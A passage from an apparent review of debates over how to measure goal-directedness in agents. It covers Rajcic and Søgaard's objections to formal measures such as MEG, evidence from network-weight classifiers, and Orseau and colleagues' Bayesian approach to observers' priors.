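Other agents make behaviour harder to interpret. If two mice compete for the same cheese, one that walks away may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, an observer has to model what each mouse expects the other to do, and this calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

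Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's other cases are weaker. In one, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it moves, so random and optimal behaviour look the same. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the verdict depends on how the observer models the situation. But if every policy leads to the same utility, the only policy in the MEG family is the uniform one and the score is 0. This is correct, because the mouse's behaviour is no evidence of a goal. The observer's model matters only if it also includes something else, such as how soon the mouse reaches the black hole.

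They think looking inside the system doesn't remove the difficulty, because different internal states can produce the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and classifiers given the networks' weights could not identify which task a network had learned. This is limited evidence against Xu and Rivera, whose classifier used a model's activity instead of its weights and did find a difference.

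*The Veto Variable* replies that a formal measure at least makes its interpretation explicit by naming the candidate goals. Orseau and colleagues go further and accept that the result is subjective. In their method, observers can start from different priors and still agree on the evidence. The random walk favours a device over an agent by about 12 to 1, so an observer who began 90% sure that the system was an agent would end up 43% sure. The method accounts for different priors, but observers who allow different goals or devices would also calculate different evidence.

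Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. They would prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations and record features such as persistence, without ascribing goals. They concede that simulations based on how people use agents today may not match future use. An observer would also have to decide what the agent is persisting at, which again raises the question of how to describe its goal.
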